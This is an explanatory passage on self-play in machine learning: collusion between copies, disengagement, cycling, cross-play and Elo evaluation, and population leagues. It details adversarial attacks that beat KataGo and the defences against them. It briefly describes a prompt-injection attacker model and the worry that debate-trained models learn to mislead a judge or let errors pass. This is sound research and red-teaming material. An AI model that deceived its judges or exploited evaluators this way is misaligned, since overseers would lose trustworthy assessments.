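Blair and Pollack also wanted to explain why self-play had failed in many other games. They described learning itself as a game, the "meta-game of learning." In one version, a teacher tries to expose a student's weaknesses and the student tries to avoid correction. When a program plays itself, it fills both roles.

The payoffs in this second game can differ from those in the original, so collusion could arise even when the original game is zero-sum. Under the hill-climbing rule, the champion's weights change only if a challenger clearly wins the contest, and a level result leaves them as they are. Selection therefore favours champions that are hard to beat by a clear margin, which they can achieve by playing well or in other ways.

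Blair and Pollack's fuller version has three roles. The performer stands for changes that make a player better at the game. The infiltrator stands for changes that help a player survive by limiting its rivals, such as habits that spread through a population and keep all the players in one part of the game. Each learner acts as the evaluator when it tests the other. The roles describe selection pressures, and no part of the program needs to intend anything.

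Suppose the positions in a game fall into two regions, X and Y. If players tend to steer into X, skill in X becomes more valuable, so selection favours players that specialise in it. Those specialists gain more from steering into X, so the steering and the specialisation reinforce each other.

Suppose 95 per cent of games already go through X. A mutation that raises the chance of winning in X by 1 percentage point but lowers it in Y by 10 raises the overall chance by 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points. Selection would favour this mutation even though it makes the player much worse at Y. A mutation that raises the chance in Y by 10 points without affecting X adds only 0.5 points overall. It would take 40,000 games to detect that gain as reliably as 400 games detect a 5-point lead.

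A second learner can interrupt the process. If learner A steers into X, learner B benefits from getting good at X, and A no longer gains much by steering there. But if both learners can steer, they can also reinforce each other. A's steering encourages B to specialise in X. Once B specialises, it also steers into X, which gives A more reason to specialise too. Which effect is stronger depends on the game. Blair and Pollack acknowledged that the roles interact in a more complicated way when A and B are the same program, but didn't analyse that case separately.

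In these terms, Pollack and Blair's mediocre stable states are equilibria of the meta-game. They modelled the name on the evolutionarily stable strategy, the biologist John Maynard Smith's term for a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Sevan Ficici had already used the phrase "mediocre stable state" in 1995. Pollack and Blair had earlier applied it to endless draws and to "a long term cooperation which merely mimics competition". Blair and Pollack's paper describes three kinds of secret pact, in which the players always aim for a draw, keep to one style of game, or take turns giving each other easy wins.

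Under Pollack and Blair's rules, taking turns looks the least stable of the three. Suppose the champion deliberately loses whenever it moves second. A challenger that does the same wins two of the four games, but it needs three to succeed. A challenger that tries in every game wins both games in which it moves first, so it needs only one of the other two. If it has an even chance in each of those, it succeeds 75 per cent of the time. If it has had little practice at moving second and wins only 5 per cent of such games, it still succeeds about 10 per cent of the time. Selection should therefore end the pact once a mutation produces a challenger that always tries.

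Cartlidge compares collusion with the informal truces on the Western Front in the First World War, when troops on both sides fired their artillery at predictable hours and avoided mealtimes. Commanders ended these truces by rotating the troops and ordering raids. But the fighting was not a zero-sum game for the soldiers, who all wanted to survive, and their truces lasted because both sides gained from them.

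Draws are more stable than thrown games, because a challenger must win to change the champion. A champion that draws with every slightly mutated copy of itself keeps its place, even if a very different opponent would beat it easily. A narrow style of play is probably the most stable of all, since neither player has to pass up a win. Improvements in positions that this style rarely reaches affect the score so little that selection hardly favors them.

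### Does backgammon prevent collusion?

Blair and Pollack thought several features of backgammon made such pacts difficult. The game has no draws, and the dice lead the players into a wide range of positions. Almost any position can follow any other, because players keep sending each other's pieces back to the start. A single decisive move therefore can't confine the rest of the game to region X, and a player would have to keep steering the game to stay there. A learner can also improve at blocking, racing and other skills separately and in any order. The trap described earlier, where a move loses until the player has learned the right follow-up, arises when skills must be learned in a particular order.

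They made a similar argument about simulated creatures that Karl Sims had evolved to compete for a cube. In theory, two creatures could collude by always keeping the cube in the left half of the arena. But no natural barrier stops a creature that is good at reaching a cube on the left from becoming good at reaching one slightly further to the right, then further still, until it covers the whole arena.

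The feature of backgammon that Pollack and Blair stressed most was that a losing player often recovers. To measure this, they had their final network play itself, collected 100 positions at each stage of the game, and played out each position 200 times with different dice. As long as the two sides could still hit each other's pieces, the chance of winning usually stayed between about 15 and 85 per cent. A player therefore can't reliably lose on purpose by opening badly, because it may still win through lucky rolls. A player that blunders early can also still win, so it can learn from the later moves. In Monopoly, which also uses dice, an early lead tends to grow.

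The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Pollack and Blair collected their figures from a fairly weak player, and they accepted that stronger players might recover less often. They also didn't test whether collusion appeared in a version of backgammon without dice, or in one with draws. The stagnation they observed happened in ordinary backgammon, which had all the supposed safeguards. They attributed it to short contests and a badly timed schedule, neither of which involves collusion.

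The dice bring variety and let weak players recover, but they also meant that a few games couldn't separate a good challenger from a lucky one. According to Pollack and Blair, earlier attempts to fix self-play in other games by adding chance had mostly failed. They took this as a sign that recovery matters more than chance, but it could equally mean that they had not yet found the feature that made the difference.

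Later work has not settled the question. Kotnik and Kalita (2003), in *The Significance of Temporal-Difference Learning in Self-Play Training*, trained the same agent to play the card game gin rummy, both by TD learning and by evolving players against one another. Evolution worked better, the reverse of Tesauro's result. This supports Pollack and Blair's view that success doesn't depend on TD learning, but gin rummy also involves chance, so the result doesn't show whether chance is necessary. Matthews (2006), in *Using Temporal Difference Learning to Train Players of Nondeterministic Board Games*, noted that TD learning had had little success in chess and Go, which have no dice. At the time, this fitted the explanation that self-play needs chance. Self-play has since produced programs that beat the best humans at Go, so dice can't be essential, although they may have made up for the weaknesses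 of early methods.

Self-play can cycle even in a zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, depending on how the learner learns. Pollack and Blair were too optimistic when they wrote that such cycles are a problem specific to games that are not zero-sum. They reasoned that appropriate self-play converges in zero-sum games. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) reports that early attempts to evolve robots with opposing goals consistently ended in endless cycles. The robots made real progress at first, then kept improving against their current opponents while getting worse against strategies that those opponents would later rediscover. In the paper's own trials with predator and prey robots, four methods that use more varied opponents all eventually produced lasting progress.

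### When one side becomes too strong

In the meta-game, players can stop learning because they suit each other too well or because one side has become much better than the other. In 1998 Ficici and Pollack wrote about the need to keep a task learnable, so that the learner always has opponents it can learn from. Disengagement, the lopsided failure described earlier, happens when the learner no longer has such opponents, and Cartlidge analysed how this comes about.

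In 1990, Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order, alongside a second population made up of the lists they had to sort. Networks scored by sorting lists, while a list scored whenever a network failed to sort it. The lists acted as parasites, forcing the networks to improve.

Suppose there are ten networks. One list defeats all ten, while another defeats only the seven worst. Only the second list distinguishes good networks from bad ones, but selection favours the first because it scores 10 rather than 7. If this continues, every remaining list defeats every network. All the networks then have the same score, as do all the lists, so the scores no longer provide the information the networks need to improve, and both populations change at random.

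This is more likely when one side's task is easier. When programs evolve to chase and evade each other, for instance, evading is often much easier at first, so the evaders can pull ahead before the pursuers have learned anything. The problem is less likely between a champion and its slightly altered copy, as long as they play both sides equally often. The risk returns if each copy has a fixed role and one role is easier.

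Cartlidge distinguishes full disengagement, in which both sides drift, from an asymmetrical form in which only one does. For example, if poker players learn never to reveal anything through their expressions, their opponents gain nothing by watching their faces and can lose the ability to read them without any effect on the score. Until that happens, a player who starts giving signals again still loses money. Once the opponents can no longer read the signals, the first players can become careless too. Irving and colleagues' worry that honest debaters would forget how to expose lies follows the same pattern.

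His classification also includes a collusive form, which covers the coin-toss predictors described earlier, half always calling heads and half always calling tails. In this form the populations don't drift, because selection works against predictors that leave their group.

Researchers have tried to prevent disengagement by changing how they reward the stronger side. Christopher Rosin's "phantom parasite", from 1997, is an imaginary opponent that beats only players with a perfect record. A player that defeats all ten real opponents loses to the phantom, and one that defeats nine beats it, so both get the same score. This removes the advantage of winning everything, though winning nine is still better than winning seven. Ficici and Pollack's "friendly competitor" adds another population. In the sorting example, a list would be rewarded for defeating a hostile population of networks while remaining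 sortable for a friendly one. Cartlidge considered this complicated and pointed out that it assumes a list can be hard for one population and easy for the other.

His own method, reduced virulence, takes its name from parasites that survive longer if they don't kill their hosts. It gives the highest reward for defeating many opponents but not all. In his experiments, it reduced disengagement in both simple and complex tasks and did better than the alternatives he tested. He knew of no method designed specifically for mediocre stability, but found that combining reduced virulence with techniques for keeping a population diverse also helped with that problem.

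All of these methods keep the weaker side learning by making the stronger side's reward depend on something other than winning. This may not matter for a sorting task, where the goal is to produce good networks and the lists are only used to train them. It could matter a great deal in debate, because a critic that got the most reward for defeating many wrong answers, but not all of them, would be rewarded for letting some errors through.

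## How can anyone tell mastery from stagnation?

A model averages an even score against its own copy no matter how well it plays, so researchers have to test it against other opponents. These can be earlier checkpoints (saved versions from the same training run), separately trained models, fixed benchmarks such as human players, or a new opponent trained only to beat the finished model. The Go program KataGo outplayed its earlier versions, rival programs and professional players, yet lost almost every game to a much weaker program trained to beat it.

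### Cross-play between checkpoints

Cross-play means matches between different checkpoints or separately trained models. Suppose a researcher saves three checkpoints and has each play a long match against each of the others, swapping sides between games. In the tables below, each cell gives the row player's share of wins. In one training run, play improves steadily:

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
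| Early | 50% | 30% | 16% |
| Middle | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Late | 84% | 70% | 50% |

In another, the learner goes round in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors:

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Middle | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Late | 30% | 70% | 50% |

Both tables have 50 per cent along the diagonal, where each checkpoint plays itself. In both, each new checkpoint beats the one before it 70 per cent of the time. The runs differ only in the match between the late and early checkpoints, so a researcher who tested each checkpoint only against its predecessor could not tell the runs apart.

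A single rating for each player can hide the difference too. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above its opponent should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games, so a 70 per cent win rate corresponds to a lead of 147 points. Ratings of 0, 147 and 294 reproduce the first table exactly, including the 84 per cent in the corner. In the second table, every checkpoint wins 70 per cent against one opponent and 30 per cent against the other. The best-fitting ratings are therefore all equal, and they predict 50 per cent for three matches that end 70–30.

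If the researcher instead rated each version only on its games against the previous one, the ratings would climb by 147 points each time, even as the learner cycled through the same strategies. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) makes the general point that final ratings have only one possible set of values when there are no cycles, and that the number of possible sets grows as cycles get stronger.

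*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) gives an exact condition for when Elo ratings can reproduce a cross-play table. It is equivalent to requiring that the odds around every loop of three players multiply to 1. In the first table, the odds are 7/3 for middle over early, 7/3 for late over middle and 9/49 for early over late, which multiply to 1. In the second table, all three odds are 7/3, which multiply to about 12.7.

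*Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) found cycles, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, among programs trained to play the card game Exploding Kittens. Fifty of the programs played in a tournament, with 500 games between each pair. Among the top 20, 15 per cent of the possible trios formed a cycle. Some of these cycles could be luck, since a quarter of all trios would form one by chance if the players were equally good. But in 26 of the 190 pairs from the top 20, the lower-rated program won by a statistically significant margin, and chance would account for only about five such results.

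The program with the highest rating lost 11 of its 49 matches and ranked only eighth by number of opponents beaten. It gained its rating by winning heavily against weak players. It won 76 per cent of its games against its easiest opponent and 37 per cent against its hardest. Another program had a slightly lower rating but lost only two matches.

Cross-play between checkpoints is a good way to detect cycles and forgotten skills, but it can't detect a weakness that every checkpoint shares and none has learned to exploit.

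### Opponents from outside the run

Separately trained models are more likely to have different habits, and a fixed benchmark has the added advantage of not changing as the learner does. But the result depends on which outside opponent is chosen. In Ananda Kumar's experiments, the three programs that had practised more against fixed opponents and less against copies of themselves did best against a random player, a rule-based program and two language models, yet finished 16th, 17th and 20th out of 20 when the trained programs played one another. Each training recipe had only one random seed, so the cause is uncertain, but neither ranking could have been used in place of the other.

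Human players are often the most convincing benchmark, because a program that has stagnated at a beginner's level cannot beat the best of them. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that played on the public ladder of an online strategy game. Over a period with 173,776 ranked games and 14,616 players, it came first under every rating method the researchers tried. It also won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the game's community considers the best ever.

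A good record against strong players doesn't mean that a program is hard to exploit. Strong players usually try to play well rather than search for one opponent's worst mistake. *Approximate exploitability* gives an example from Leduc poker, a game small enough to calculate a best response exactly. A learning program lost an average of 0.72 units a game to a player close to equilibrium. Best responses would have won 4.78 units in total across the two seats, or 2.39 a game. By this measure, the program was slightly more exploitable than a player who chose every move at random.

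### Training an attacker

In games too large for exploitability to be calculated exactly, researchers can freeze the model so that it stops learning, then train a new player, the attacker, against it by ordinary reinforcement learning. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and perfect players would each win half the time, an attacker that wins 97 per cent of games shows that the model's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

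The attacker's winnings give only a lower bound on a program's exploitability, since a better attacker might win more. In tests where the true exploitability was known, the attackers in *Approximate exploitability* found 93 per cent of it for the Leduc program, but only 69 per cent for a poker player that called every bet. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack can fail because the attacker didn't train for long enough or got stuck.

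Repeating the attack on successive checkpoints can also measure progress. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. Attackers won about 1 unit a round against a version trained for 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 against later versions. Solly had at least become harder to exploit by that method.

Exploitability alone is a crude measure of skill. As *Approximate exploitability* points out, a chess program that always resigns and a strong one that loses to a single line of play are both as exploitable as possible. The strong program's weakness is harder to find, so it helps to know how much training an opponent needed to exploit a program, as well as how often that opponent won.

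### The attacks on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to control more of the board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned Go by self-play. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and it searches ahead before each move. The amount of search is measured in "visits".

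Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. Each attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers first had it play an early KataGo checkpoint, then moved it to a stronger one each time it won often enough.

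Training the first attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the attacker won 99.9 per cent of games by tricking it into passing, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against the patched program, with about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It still won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than any human. Against the unpatched program with ten million visits a move, which takes over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware, it won 72 per cent of 50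 games.

The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would. But its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

Apart from this trick, the attacker plays poorly. The result is a cycle like the one in the second table, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even amateurs beat the attacker. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* argued that such cycles become rarer as players improve, but this one involves a program far stronger than any human.

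People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. He beat a top bot on a public Go server in 14 of 15 games, according to the project's *Human games* collection. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost unbeatable. Others have since used the attack against several more leading Go programs.

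Matches between those programs would have been a poor way to find the weakness, because they all had it. Human opponents hadn't found it either. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the program this way before.

### How the defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after further training against that version, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

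Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suspected that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large rings.

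The table gives the results of new attacks on each defence. The last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker with that used to train the defender.

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins | Relative computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
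| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The "gift" attack was new and induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. The last figure in the table is high mainly because the vision transformer had relatively little training, though it still played at about the level of the best humans when given enough search.

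Cross-play during the nine rounds looked like steady progress. With at least 16 visits, each new defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, and the attackers generally beat all the earlier defenders. But a new attacker that had never met the intermediate versions still won 81 per cent of its games against the final defender at 512 visits. It won 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the training gave some protection. The training also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go, since the original version beat the final defender in 66 per cent of games.

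The same experiment shows why a failed attack is weak evidence that a defender is safe. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did fairly badly against the defenders they had trained to beat. But the final attacker beat all of those defenders, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

### What went wrong in KataGo's training

KataGo is an example of narrow play. Its average play is superhuman, but it makes an error that self-play rarely or never punished. The attacks give no evidence of low effort or a truce, since KataGo played to win throughout and kept getting stronger at ordinary Go.

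Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same strength and way of thinking may discourage exploration. That would fit the trap described earlier with moves A and B. A player that sets up the ring but can't capture it will usually lose, so training would discourage the setup.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The vision transformer ruled out convolutional networks as the sole cause, but all the programs learned by similar methods and used deep neural networks. Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation either. KataGo's developer gave it many examples of the attack, and it still failed to recognise slightly different rings that a human would handle just as easily.

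In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a handicap match. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that in the deciding game he had a two-stone head start and five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. The game was mostly a contest over territory, with no fierce fighting in the middle. The head start was worth about 18.5 points and Shin won by 11.5, so KataGo gained about 7 points on him. The match tested ordinary strength under unequal conditions and is weak evidence about whether the ring attack still works.

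### Tasks without an outside score

The rules of Go determine who won, but in a debate about a question that nobody can check, the only score is the judge's verdict, so every cell of a cross-play table depends on that verdict. A later checkpoint might beat an earlier one because it argues more accurately or because it has learned to mislead the judge. An attacker trained to win could also succeed in either way.

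Researchers can tell mastery from stagnation by including some questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. They can then measure how often the judge reaches the right verdict, as well as which debater wins. This helps with the harder questions only if the models behave the same way on both kinds.

Keeping the test separate from the training contest also helps. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained one language model to attack others with prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack the model that reads it. The researchers tracked the attacker's success in training but judged the defenders on a separate set of tests, where their resistance rose fairly steadily. Success is easier to judge in these attacks than in most debates, because an evaluator can check whether the defender followed the planted instruction.

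When the two roles are different, the cross-play table needs to separate them. Suppose the proposer's share of wins in self-play rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The researcher can have the early and late proposers each face the early and late critics, and might find either of these patterns:

| Match | Both roles improved | Only the critic changed, for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Early proposer, early critic | 50% | 50% |
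| Early proposer, late critic | 40% | 60% |
| Late proposer, early critic | 70% | 50% |
| Late proposer, late critic | 60% | 60% |

Self-play produces only the results in the top and bottom rows, which are the same for mastery and stagnation. The middle rows show whether the late critic does better or worse than the early one against the same proposer, at least according to the judge. The same caveat applies to cross-play results from debate training.

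Training an attacker is harder in language than in Go. Wang and colleagues started theirs from random weights, partly to encourage it to explore strategies that KataGo had missed. A language model with random weights can't write a sentence, so an attacker in a debate would have to start from a trained model, perhaps even the one under test, and might miss the same errors. The attacker would also get no reward for exposing an error that the judge couldn't recognise. The estimate of exploitability could therefore be low because of the limits of the attacker or the judge, even if the model still made serious mistakes.

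## Do more varied opponents keep play improving?

The usual remedy for cycling and narrow play is population training, in which a program learns against a pool of different opponents instead of only its current copy. A program that has to keep beating many styles is less likely to forget how to beat the old ones. But the best-known successes of self-play came without a broad pool.

### Superhuman Go from a single lineage

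AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned Go only from its own games. DeepMind (2017), which built it, presented this as an advantage because human knowledge no longer limited the program. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its rating rose smoothly, without the oscillation and forgetting that earlier researchers had warned of. A successor, AlphaZero, mastered Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) through self-play.

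AlphaGo Zero's search explains much of this. Like KataGo's, its network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At each step of a simulation, it added the average result of earlier simulations through each possible move to a bonus for that move, then chose the move with the highest total. The bonus was proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is how often the search has already tried it. Leaving out the constant, a move with a probability of 0.6 that the search has tried 59 times gets a bonus of 0.6/60 = 0.01. An untried move with a probability of 0.02 gets a bonus of 0.02, so the search looks at moves the network would rarely play.

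The program then chose its move according to how often the search had tried each one. Training adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result, v is the network's estimate of it, and π and p are the probabilities that the search and the network gave each move. The network therefore learned to predict both the winner and the outcome of its own search.

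In ordinary self-play, a program learns only from who won, which reveals little about any single move when the players are equal. AlphaGo Zero's search corrected its network at every position where their move preferences differed, even in games it lost. Search also reduces the problem described earlier, in which move A loses until the player has mastered move B. A simulation can try A followed by B before the network has learned to play either, but this helps only if the network rates the resulting position as good.

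The rules of Go also helped, because the program used them to score each finished game and determine the winner. Even if two copies of the program misjudged a position in the same way, their agreement couldn't change that result.

A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Its network alone, always playing the most probable move, was rated 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

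AlphaGo Zero reached a very high level through self-play without a pool, but a pool might still have improved it. Silver and colleagues measured its strength against other programs, not its exploitability, and the attacks on KataGo show that a strong program can still be very exploitable. AlphaGo Zero also learned unevenly. It was late to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners. The kind of search it uses is also much harder when players hide information from each other, and for such games researchers have relied more on pools.

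### Answering all past opponents

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is the simplest way to use a pool. At each step, the learner finds a best response to the average of all its past versions. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* explains that playing the average means picking one past version at random before a game and using it until the game ends.

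In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that only tries to beat its latest version cycles forever. The table shows what happens if it plays the best reply to the average of its past versions instead. When two replies are equally good, the learner picks the one it has used less.

| Past versions | Best response | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rock | Paper | 1 |
| 1 rock, 1 paper | Paper | 1/2 |
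| 1 rock, 2 paper | Scissors | 1/3 |
| 1 rock, 2 paper, 1 scissors | Scissors | 1/4 |
| 1 rock, 2 paper, 2 scissors | Scissors | 1/5 |
| 1 rock, 2 paper, 3 scissors | Rock | 1/6 |

Each new version still plays a single move every time, so it is as easy to exploit as the first. Only the average of the versions improves, and in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the exploitability of that average converges to zero. To use the average, a researcher has to keep every version or train another network to imitate the whole collection.

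A second method, double oracle, gives some past versions more weight than others. It starts with a pool of one player and repeats four steps:

1. Play every member of the pool against every other and record the average scores.
2. Treat the choice of a member as a game in itself, and calculate the equilibrium. This gives each member a probability.
3. Find a best response to that mixture.
4. Add the new player to the pool.

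In rock-paper-scissors, a pool that starts with only rock adds paper. The equilibrium between those two is always to play paper, so the next addition is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and no new player can gain against it. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) apply the same procedure to large games, using reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response in the third step.

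The equilibrium in the second step can put nearly all its weight on one opponent, as it did on the move "paper". *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which uses language models to write each new player as a computer program, warns that the response may then beat that opponent but do badly against the rest of the pool. An average can hide this weakness. In the study's results for repeated rock-paper-scissors, a program written without any information about its opponents earned an average return of 135 against a population, yet its exploitability within that population was 614. AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, reduced that exploitability to 25.

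### Populations and leagues

Fictitious play and PSRO add one player at a time. For Capture the Flag, a team game built on the shooter Quake III Arena, DeepMind instead trained many agents at once as one another's team-mates and opponents. From time to time, the system replaced a weak agent with a copy of a stronger one and slightly changed the copy's settings, such as how far each update moved its weights. This procedure, called population-based training, searches for good learning settings while the agents learn to play. The resulting agents outplayed strong human players.

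AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league whose members had different goals. The main agents tried to beat every agent in the league, including saved versions of themselves. Main exploiters tried only to beat the current main agents, so they could specialise in one trick. League exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Once an exploiter succeeded, a saved copy of it stayed in the league and the main agents had to learn a defence. Exploiters find weaknesses, like the attackers that researchers trained against KataGo, but they do it while the main program is still learning.

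AlphaStar also used prioritised fictitious self-play, which favours opponents that a learner can still learn from. One version weights each opponent by x(1 − x), where x is the learner's chance of beating that opponent. If a learner beats three opponents 50, 90 and 99 per cent of the time, it plays them in about 71, 26 and 3 per cent of its games, respectively.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler league. The learner faces its own checkpoints three-quarters of the time, eventually choosing from about 55 of them. Otherwise it faces one of 20 fixed opponents. Four of these learned only to set fast laps and ignore other racers, and the other 16 are saved versions of agents that trained independently. The researchers included them because opponents from self-play have similar tendencies.

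### Pools against plain self-play

Direct comparisons favour pools less clearly than the theory might suggest. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared two versions of a card-playing program, one trained against its current copy and the other against earlier checkpoints. The version trained against its current copy won 90.1 per cent of games against a random player, 64.8 per cent against a simple greedy one and 43.5 per cent against the strongest test program, compared with 88.7, 61.6 and 40.6 per cent for the version trained against checkpoints. The old checkpoints added variety but were weaker, so they put less pressure on the learner to improve. Training was limited, and the pool might have done better in a longer run. The test opponents were also fixed programs that weren't trained to exploit the finished player.

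*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* did measure exploitability, on a much larger scale. The researchers ran seven algorithms on five games with hidden information, including Liar's Dice and versions of Hex and noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm on each game, then repeated the best five with ten new random seeds, for a total of 7,000 runs.

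Three ordinary gradient methods in self-play had the lowest exploitability overall. A neural version of fictitious play sometimes matched them but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in three of the games and only sometimes found an equilibrium in a fourth. The researchers stress that they tested one version of each method, for 10 million steps, on games that were mostly alike. In preliminary experiments, all the algorithms kept improving past that point, so the slower ones might have caught up.

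This is strong evidence against the common belief that plain self-play is bound to fail in games with hidden information. However, the successful methods used more entropy regularisation (a reward for keeping moves unpredictable) than usual, so even a single policy provided some variety. If a player's copy mixes its moves, the player must prepare for all of them and may not need a separate opponent for each.

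The opponents in a pool can also be too hard. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), language models competed on mathematics problems under four rules for choosing opponents. All four rules beat the 85.7 per cent scored by a single-model baseline. Moving gradually towards harder opponents gave 87.8 per cent, while choosing very hard opponents throughout gave 86.1 per cent. The ranking is uncertain because the gaps are small and the default rule ran for eight rounds while the others ran for two.

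### Why middling players go round in circles

Whether a pool helps may depend on how good the learner already is. Balduzzi and colleagues split the scores in a game into a transitive part, where the more skilled player wins by a margin that depends on the difference in skill, and a cyclic part, where styles beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, by Wojciech Czarnecki, Balduzzi and others, claims that in many games the variety of styles that beat one another in cycles is small among the weakest players, largest among middling ones and small again among the best, since there are few ways to play almost perfectly. If height represents skill and width represents this variety, these games have the shape of a spinning top.

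A simple formula shows why width matters. Suppose each player has a skill s and a style, which is an angle θ on a circle. Player v scores

(s_v − s_w) + r sin(θ_v − θ_w)

against player w, where r is the width of the top at their level. When both players have the same style, only skill matters. If r is 3, a new version can move a quarter of the way round the circle and gain 3 points from its style. It then beats its predecessor even if it has lost 2 points of skill. After four such moves it has returned to its original style with 8 points less skill, having beaten the previous version every time. If r is only 0.1, a new version can beat its predecessor only by improving, or by losing almost no skill.

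A pool removes this shortcut. If the learner faces two equally skilled opponents with opposite styles, its own style helps against one as much as it hurts against the other, so its average score depends only on the difference in skill. In a real game, styles vary in many more ways, so the pool has to be larger.

On this account, a lone lineage is most likely to get stuck at a middling level, where it also needs the largest pool of opponents. A learner that starts by imitating expert players might skip that level. A lone lineage can also get through it, as AlphaGo Zero did when it progressed from random play through every level without visible cycling. Its search may have helped, because it tests each move against many possible replies instead of only the ones a particular opponent tends to play.

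The shape also depends on which players researchers sample. If all the sampled players try to play well, few will be odd specialists like the attackers that beat KataGo, so the top can look narrower than it is.

### A proof that variety isn't enough

In *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, Benford and Lehre (2025) proved results about a game they designed to be hard to learn. In each of its n challenges, the challenger picks one of two questions and the responder gives one of two answers. The players swap roles only if the answer is wrong, and whoever is the challenger after the last challenge loses. A perfect player needs the right answer to all 2n questions, but only n of them come up in a single game.

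Suppose there are 20 challenges, and a player who starts as responder knows every answer except one in the first challenge. An opponent that plays at random asks that question half the time. The player then becomes the challenger, and loses only if the opponent guesses all 19 remaining answers correctly. The player therefore loses about one game in a million because of the mistake, so random opponents would almost never reveal it. A perfect opponent that chose its questions at random would win half of all games because of the same mistake. But a beginner who answered at random would beat that perfect opponent only about once in a million games, and so would learn almost nothing from it.

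Random opponents are as varied as possible, but they never get any better. Benford and Lehre proved that they aren't enough for a broad class of evolutionary methods. For any such method, there is a version of the game in which it has at most a 2^(−n/8) chance of finding perfect play within 2^(n/8) games. With n = 160 challenges, that is a chance of less than one in a million after a million games.

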